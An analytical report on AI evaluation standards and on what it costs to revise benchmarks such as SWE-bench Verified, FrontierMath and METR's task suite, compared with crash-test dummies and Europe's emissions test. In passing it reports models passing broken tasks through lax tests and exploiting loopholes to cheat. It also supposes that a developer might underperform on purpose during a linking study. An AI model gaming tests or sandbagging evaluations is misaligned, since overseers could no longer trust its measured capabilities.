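| California's AB 1405 | Auditors' independence, records and reports | Auditors of compliance with the state's AI laws |

The legally binding documents leave the choice of test open, and only one non-binding document specifies a test. Lock-in through law is therefore mostly a future risk. It would arise if a statute, a harmonised standard or a large buyer adopted something like AILuminate's grades.

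### Standards written by the companies

AI companies are also setting standards for themselves. In December 2026 the White House met the six companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor the safety of its models, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. These milestones concern auditors and controls more than particular tests, but the auditors will need working methods within weeks, and they could keep using methods they chose in a hurry.

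OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have a more ambitious plan. OpenAI said in September that the three were working on a standards body, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that they were considering self-regulation modeled on the organization that oversees American brokers. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing people familiar with the plan, that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

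The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the brokers' organization. Without similar government oversight, the laboratories' body could revise its methods quickly, but nobody outside could make it adopt a test on which its members did badly. The three companies know a great deal about evaluating advanced models, and they also have an interest in the results. Independent researchers would need access to the data behind any standard the body adopted to tell whether the companies' expertise or their interest had influenced it more.

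### Slow bodies and fast ones

Formal standards bodies' procedures make it harder for a few companies to control a standard, but they take time. Huw Roberts and Marta Ziosi studied standards for advanced AI through 50 interviews and found that an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months. They recommend that formal bodies handle settled matters and leave frontier methods to faster bodies.

A formal standard for GLUE, the language test that researchers replaced after about a year, would have been out of date when it appeared. If a standards body had started work when GLUE came out in April 2018, it would have published the standard between October 2019 and April 2021. The best systems had already passed the human score on GLUE by October 2019, and the test could no longer distinguish them. By April 2021, they had also passed the human score on GLUE's successor.

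Researchers used the word error rate in speech recognition for decades, so it would still have been in use well after a standard was finished. Rules for calculating uncertainty or recording a model's version would probably last long enough too. So the division that Roberts and Ziosi propose makes sense for the cases at either extreme.

Interviews are good evidence of how long committees take and what frustrates their members, but they cannot show how evaluation research would have gone under a different arrangement. The people interviewed may also share a view of which matters are settled, which is the difficult thing to judge. The six-month rule for schizophrenia, for example, looked settled once DSM-III had adopted it. A fast body should therefore have to show more than wide use before it passes a method to a slow one. This evidence could include outside studies in which the test predicted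 how models behaved in real use.

### Too weak, or too soon

Many commenters on these efforts want them to go further. In March 2026, a coalition of civil rights and civil society groups praised the effort in NIST's AI 800-2 to improve validity and reproducibility, and said they hoped NIST would strengthen and expand it (National Fair Housing Alliance, *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, 2026). The draft concentrates on capabilities, so a lender could follow it closely and still learn little about whether its system treats applicants fairly. Another commenter asked NIST to make reliability a separate objective, since NIST's general framework for AI risk treats validity and reliability as the basis for everything else.

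Others object that voluntary guidance lacks force. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Newsom accuses the federal government of leaving companies to regulate themselves. This is a serious objection to relying on voluntary disclosure, because developers have a poor record of publishing even the basic settings behind their scores.

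People who worry about standardizing too early can cite the official documents. The institutes could not agree on a reporting template, they put off addressing agents and how to interpret results, and NIST called its own practices preliminary. A legislature that made the current guidance mandatory would be enforcing advice that its writers considered unfinished.

The same people often call for broader guidance and more legal force, but these are different demands. NIST can add advice on reliability or fairness at little risk to research, as long as evaluators remain free to disagree with it. Legal requirements are easier to justify for disclosure and independence than for methods, because an evaluator who must use one scoring rule has less reason to look for a better one.

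AI agents have already caused damage outside their test environments, so regulators cannot reasonably postpone all testing until researchers agree on how to test. They can require tests now, accept several methods, and ask for the full records.

### Has anyone measured the effect?

In *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards*, a paper written for NIST, Lane (2025) observes that most standards bodies do not track a standard's effects after completing it, and that there is no shared method for doing so. She proposes borrowing methods used to evaluate public programmes. These methods distinguish a programme's outputs from its outcomes. For an evaluation standard, the number of laboratories that adopt it is an output, and better decisions about AI systems would be an outcome.

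In January 2026 NIST published another report on the subject, GCR 26-069. According to the report, measuring the effects of developing AI standards could support American innovation. It lists convergence on basic concepts and terminology among the purposes of such standards. Convergence is easy to count, but it would be a poor measure of success here because it would be high even if every laboratory adopted a bad test and kept it for ten years.

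Nobody seems to have measured whether a standard for AI evaluation makes evaluations better. The nearest equivalent is perhaps the economic study of TREC, which relied on users' estimates of the programme's value to them. A better study is now possible because recent audits provide a baseline from before the new guidance could have had much effect. If a 2028 repeat of Bean and colleagues' review found that 60% of papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, up from 16%, reporting would clearly have improved, though the guidance might not have been the cause.

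To learn whether the guidance makes tests more valid, researchers would have to compare tests that followed it with tests that did not, and see which better predicted how models behaved in use. The comparison would be most convincing if institutes or funders adopted the guidance at different times. It also requires some evaluators who still work in other ways, and they will be harder to find once laws and contracts refer to the guidance.

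## What it costs to revise a software test and a physical one

The temperature scale went about twenty years between revisions, and an error in the ohm went uncorrected for almost thirty. People who want AI evaluators to agree early can answer that an AI evaluation is software, so anyone who finds a fault can publish a better version the same week. If so, the switching cost that the economists' models depend on is close to zero, and adopting a provisional standard carries little risk.

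But editing a file is only one part of a revision. Somebody has to write new tasks, check that they are fair and, if the test compares models with people, measure how people perform on them. Evaluators then rerun the models and work out how old scores relate to new ones, and whoever relies on the test has to accept the new version. Several well-known tests went through some or all of this in 2026.

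### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 bug reports, because some automated tests in the original SWE-bench of 2023 rejected good repairs. It had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original, and in August 2024 it released the 500 that passed. OpenAI abandoned the set eighteen months later, on 23 February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

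The first is that many faults had survived the review. OpenAI took the 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In one, the automated tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. A model that solved all the sound problems and none of the faulty ones would score at most 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

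The second reason is that the models had been trained on the answers. The bug reports and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI tested models from three companies, and for some problems each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Fixing this requires problems that the models have never been trained on, so correcting the automated tests would not have been enough.

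OpenAI announced no corrected version and no way to convert old scores. It asked other developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark too, but could not make them. Only days before, the maintainers of SWE-bench had published new results for current models, as Willison noted in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, still publishes scores using 484 of the 500 problems, though its *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the test "Flawed".

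OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark that Scale AI had released in September 2025, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. The top score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the best models must have passed some of the broken tasks too. They could do so because some of the automated tests accepted incomplete repairs.

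A laboratory that followed OpenAI's advice in February had to reconsider less than five months later. A buyer who had written SWE-bench Verified into a contract would have had to amend it twice, and OpenAI named no replacement the second time.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, most of them secret. A typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem. Epoch AI then had a random sample reviewed again and found errors in about one problem in twenty, a rate it called comparable to that of other major benchmarks.

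On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a second version a month later. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350. The two rounds of human review may have counted errors less strictly than the later one, but the difference between 5% and 42% is so large that the human experts probably missed most of the errors.

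Epoch handled the old scores better than OpenAI did. It kept the first version available and published scores on the second for a selection of well-known models. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose and the ranking stayed much the same. Comparisons between models based on the first version therefore mostly held, but its scores understated the share of such problems the models could solve.

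### METR's new tasks and its faulty curve

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, from its results on a fixed collection of tasks. In January 2026, METR revised the collection it had used since the previous March (METR, 2026). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. Most of the tasks it changed or removed had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that made cheating easy. METR also moved to Inspect, the shared software from the UK's AI Security Institute.

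Some models' horizons changed substantially in the revision. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The doubling time for the best horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes this partly to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks, so part of the apparent acceleration came from changes to the test.

The second revision, on 3 March, needed no new tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its results. The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the time horizon, the task length at which that chance is 50%, and β is how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. METR meant to choose the values of h and β that best fitted the results, but its program also penalized steep curves. Strong models succeed at most of the tasks, so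 their curves reach 50% only near the longest ones, and a curve that is too shallow overstates the horizon. METR (2026) found that removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

This kind of revision required the least work. METR changed a setting and repeated the calculation on stored results, without rerunning any model on the tasks. The mistake had mattered less for the weaker models of earlier years, which may be why it lasted.

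| Test | How long the fault stood | Who found it | Earlier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 18 months | OpenAI, which made it | Left as they were |
| SWE-bench Pro | About 10 months | OpenAI, a user | Left as they were |
| FrontierMath | 15 months (12 for the hardest problems) | Epoch, its maker, with AI help | First version kept, some models rescored |
| METR's tasks | 10 months | METR | 14 of 33 models tested again |
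| METR's curve | Up to a year | METR does not name the finder | Recalculated |

These delays are much shorter than those in the history of the ohm, but they seem less short compared with how long the tests stay useful. SWE-bench Pro was faulty the whole time scores on it rose from 23% to 80%, and METR's larger collection was already "nearly saturated" by METR's progress report for February. The table also includes only faults that somebody found. OpenAI began auditing SWE-bench Verified after progress on it had slowed, and a faulty test on which scores kept rising might have gone unnoticed for longer.

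### Writing and checking the tasks

Good tasks are expensive enough that METR has limited how many it makes. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one author of METR's original paper explains that the team made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. Epoch approached several funders for FrontierMath before OpenAI agreed to pay. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the 300 questions it commissioned and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50. A body that has to replace its questions often will need steady funding, and the companies with the most to spend are the ones whose models it tests.

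Checking takes at least as much attention. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, five engineers separately reviewed each of 286 suspicious tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews. If each review took an hour and an engineer cost $100 an hour, the reviews alone would cost $143,000.

AI has begun to reduce the work of revising a software test. OpenAI's agents, which could run the code, read the surrounding files and study how models had failed, judged 200 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks broken, while the engineers judged 249 broken. The agents were worst at noticing lax tests, which they reported in 4.1% of the benchmark, compared with 9.4% for the engineers. Neither figure covers the 445 tasks that the first automatic filter passed, because the engineers looked only at the tasks it flagged. OpenAI thinks such flaws are much easier to find than they were a short time ago, and Epoch's experience with FrontierMath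 supports this.

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check a proof without human help. Epoch AI calls verifying proofs in ordinary language "extremely labor intensive", and a newer set of 68 problems instead requires proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer confirm every step. People must still check that each problem is stated correctly in Lean. Few constructs outside mathematics and programming allow even this much automation.

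Human baselines are harder to speed up. METR needs to know how long each task takes a skilled person, so it pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks. The new collection has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only 5 of them. One successful attempt at each of the other 26 would take at least 208 working hours, and three at each would take at least 624, not counting time spent by people who give up.

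METR uses estimates for those tasks instead. Its analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 12 hours might really take anywhere from 3 to 48 hours. METR calculates that correcting for errors in task length could lower the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, though it regards the figure as very uncertain. Using estimates saved money on human measurement and let METR publish a revision sooner, but it increased the error in the result.

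### Running the models again

Rerunning a language test used to cost almost nothing. Weidinger and colleagues point out that anyone could run GLUE on a laptop in a few hours. But testing 30 models with HELM in 2022 cost Stanford $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones, even though two companies let it use their models for free.

Agents cost more to evaluate because they take many steps on each task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on nine benchmarks, with one run per combination of model and harness. A typical run on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified cost $163, and the most expensive cost $1,600. At the same rates, a run on all 500 problems would cost about $1,600 typically and $16,000 at most. The harness also affects the cost. *EarlyEval* (2026)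 reports several hundred dollars for a full run with a different harness.

Other recent benchmarks vary even more:

- *Video2World* (2026) tested nine coding agents on 222 tasks for about $9,700 in fees and 1,044 hours of the agents' time.
- *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests whether models can operate a computer, ran each model only once. It followed the practice of an earlier benchmark whose runs cost up to thousands of dollars per model.
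- *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested ten agents on 200 problems in planning experiments for about $50 in fees.

Even expensive AI evaluation runs are cheap compared with physical tests such as crash tests, which destroy a car each time. A large laboratory or a government institute can easily afford these runs, but a university group may not be able to. This matters because outside groups are the most likely to find faults the makers have missed.

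The fees also leave out people's time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes about 1,000 runs per model, which should take a day. In practice an evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, because software breaks, tasks need repair and several people have to check suspected cheating.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined records of model prices and benchmark results from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the best models on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and did more reasoning before they answered. If a run with the best model costs $1,000 today, a run with the best model in two years would cost $9,000 at the lower rate of increase and $324,000 at the upper rate. The upper rate is unlikely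 to last, but even the lower one would soon make repeated runs a serious expense.

The falling price helps evaluators less than it seems to, because much of the fall comes from new, cheap models matching the scores of old, expensive ones. That helps a customer who only wants the ability, but an evaluator who needs to know how an old model does on a revised test still has to run the old model.

She could save money by using fewer tasks. Ndzomga kept only tasks that earlier agents had solved in 30 to 70% of attempts, which removed 44 to 70% of the tasks. Small sets can rank agents well, with the best methods ordering about 90% of pairs correctly even for agents on an unfamiliar harness. But for those agents the methods predicted the scores themselves much less well, explaining 65% of the variation between agents, compared with 90% in the easiest case. A buyer who only wants the best agent can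 therefore use the short test, but it is a poor basis for converting old scores into new ones.

### A score that nobody can convert

Suppose evaluators replace an old test with a new one and run two models, P and Q, on both. A third model, R, did well on the old test, but its developer has since withdrawn it.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 30 |
| Q | 60 | 48 |
| R | 80 | ? |

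P and Q are 20 points apart on the old test and 18 apart on the new one. A straight line through their scores gives a new score of 0.9 times the old one, minus 6. R's old score of 80 therefore converts to 0.9 × 80 − 6, or 66.

Nobody can check the prediction for R, and it could be wrong for several reasons. An S-shaped curve, of the kind METR uses for success rates, fits P and Q just as exactly but gives R about 70. The straight line also magnifies chance errors, because R lies outside the range of P and Q. If chance raised Q's score on the new test and Q would normally get 46, the prediction for R falls by twice as much as Q's score, to 62. R may also have memorized some of the old test. If 20 of its 80 points came from memorized answers to problems it could not otherwise solve, it was no better than Q and would score about 48 on fresh problems.

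A new model scores 68. It is ahead of R if the straight line is right and behind if the curve is right, so the evaluators can't tell whether the best models have improved since R. Testing more models on both versions would help them choose between the line and the curve, but would not show what R had memorized.

METR's January revision shows how badly an extrapolation of this kind can fail. METR gives old and new horizons for five models released in 2025, and all five rose, by 7 to 55%. The horizons of the two versions of GPT-4 fell, by 35 and 57%. Some of this is noise, since METR's ranges are wide, but somebody extrapolating from the five 2025 models would probably have predicted a rise for older models too.

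METR could find this out because it had tested one of those versions on the new tasks before the provider retired it. It did not retest 19 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. Its trend since 2019 combines old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new estimates for later models. The combined trend has the same doubling time as before, 196 days, but this is weak evidence that the two sets of tasks give similar results for the early models, because both trends use the same early figures.

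METR handled its change of software more carefully. It ran five models on the old tasks with both the old software and Inspect, so it could separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks, which an evaluator who changes both at once can't do. The software had a fairly small effect, although two of the models did significantly better with the old software.

Evaluators can reduce the problem of withdrawn models by preparing for it. About 100 of METR's old tasks went into the new collection unchanged, so a retired model's stored results on them are still valid. The same is true of about 200 FrontierMath problems. If only a problem's official answer was wrong, evaluators can re-mark the stored answers, but if its wording changed, they need to run the model again. A standard could therefore require developers to keep retired models available to evaluators for some years, for which developers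 would need storage and some staff time.

### The crash dummy

General Motors introduced the Hybrid III crash dummy in 1976. Its standard version represents an average American man of the time, about 1.75 metres tall and weighing 78 kilograms. American regulators first allowed carmakers to use it in 1986, alongside an older dummy, and in 1997 made it compulsory for the main frontal crash tests, which still require it.

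THOR, a crash-test dummy that the US road safety agency began developing in the 1990s, is better than the Hybrid III. The Hybrid III measures chest compression at a single point in the middle, although a seat belt runs diagonally and presses harder on one side. THOR measures it at four points and has a more lifelike spine and neck.

Hardware caused part of the long delay. Engineers needed experiments on human bodies to learn how a chest responds to a belt, and then had to build dummies that behaved the same way from one copy to the next and survived repeated crashes. But Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for car buyers in Europe, has used THOR in frontal tests since 2020. The American agency proposed using THOR for its consumer ratings in 2015 and proposed adding it to the official list of dummies in 2023.

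So missing hardware cannot be the main explanation for the delay since 2020. A ratings organization can change its test by announcing a new procedure, but a regulator has to publish a proposal, answer comments, justify the cost and be ready to defend the rule in court. Carmakers have also designed their belts and airbags around the old dummy. Some of this caution is reasonable, because a car that fails a regulatory test cannot be sold, while a car with a poor rating can.

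### Europe's driving cycle

Europe's old emissions test, the New European Driving Cycle, separates the two kinds of delay more clearly because it was almost software. It was a list of speeds that a driver followed in a laboratory, with the car's wheels on rollers, while instruments measured the exhaust. The urban part dated from 1970, and regulators added a faster part in 1990. The whole test lasted about 20 minutes, with gentle acceleration and an average speed of about 34 kilometres an hour.

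Real driving is less gentle than the test, and carmakers became good at exploiting the test's tolerances. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that in 2001 cars emitted about 8% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test, and by 2015 about 40% more, a growing gap that was publicly known for years.

The United Nations began work on a replacement, the WLTP, in 2007. Researchers collected about 765,000 kilometres of driving data from several countries, and the UN adopted the new procedure in 2014. The EU applied it to new types of car in September 2017 and to all new cars a year later. The change didn't require a new kind of machine, since laboratories already had rollers and exhaust analysers. The science and the international negotiation took about seven years, and European legislation and preparation took another three or four.

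Interested parties slowed and shaped the change. *The Guardian* reported in 2015 that Britain, France and Germany had lobbied to keep some of the old test's loopholes in the new one. The change also left Volkswagen storing unsold cars in 2018, some of them at Berlin's unfinished airport, because it could not get all its models through the new test in time.

The EU also needed a linking study, because it had set its carbon dioxide limits for 2021 in terms of the old cycle. The European Commission's scientists wrote a program that used a car's results on the new test to calculate what the car would have emitted on the old one. They could do this because physics relates an engine's load to its fuel consumption. An evaluator has no similar relation for predicting how model R would do on new tasks.

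Even with the physics to rely on, carmakers had a reason to distort the link between the old and new tests. The EU planned to base each carmaker's later limits partly on its 2020 results from the new test, so a higher 2020 figure would earn it a looser limit afterwards. In 2018 the Commission found that carmakers were declaring emissions about 4.5% higher on average than the measured values, and the EU switched to measured values for setting the limits. AI developers could face the same temptation. If a regulator resets a pass mark according to how current models do on a new test of dangerous capabilities, a developer may gain by not trying very hard during the linking study.

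### Which costs software removes

Distributing a corrected software test and recalculating results from stored data are both very cheap. METR made its March fix this way, and the ohm's correction was about as simple. AI is also making it cheaper to find faulty tasks. A well-funded body can afford to rerun a model that is still available, though the best models are becoming more expensive to run.

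Programming does little to reduce the other work of revising a software test. Experts still have to write tasks and decide whether they are fair, and a person still needs eight hours to do an eight-hour task. Programming also can't restore access to a withdrawn model. A revised test needs new evidence that it measures the intended construct, which none of the 2026 audits set out to provide.

Changing an AI evaluation has hardly ever required renewed approval so far. OpenAI dropped two benchmarks by publishing two articles, and didn't need anyone else to agree. BLEU stayed in use for well over a decade after the main critique of it, although it was a few lines of code and there was no legal obstacle to replacing it. A legal obstacle could make the delay resemble the driving cycle's, and a formal standards body takes 18 to 36 months to write a standard in any case.

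A legal threshold would also give people a stake in errors that are now merely embarrassing. Suppose a law had imposed extra duties on developers of any model with a time horizon above 13 hours, and METR's correction had lowered a model's horizon from 15 hours to 12. A change to one setting in a statistical program would have freed the developer from those duties. If the correction had instead raised the model above the threshold, the developer's lawyers would have had strong reason to contest it. With no such law in place, METR corrected the mistake when it found it, and users only had to read the new figures.
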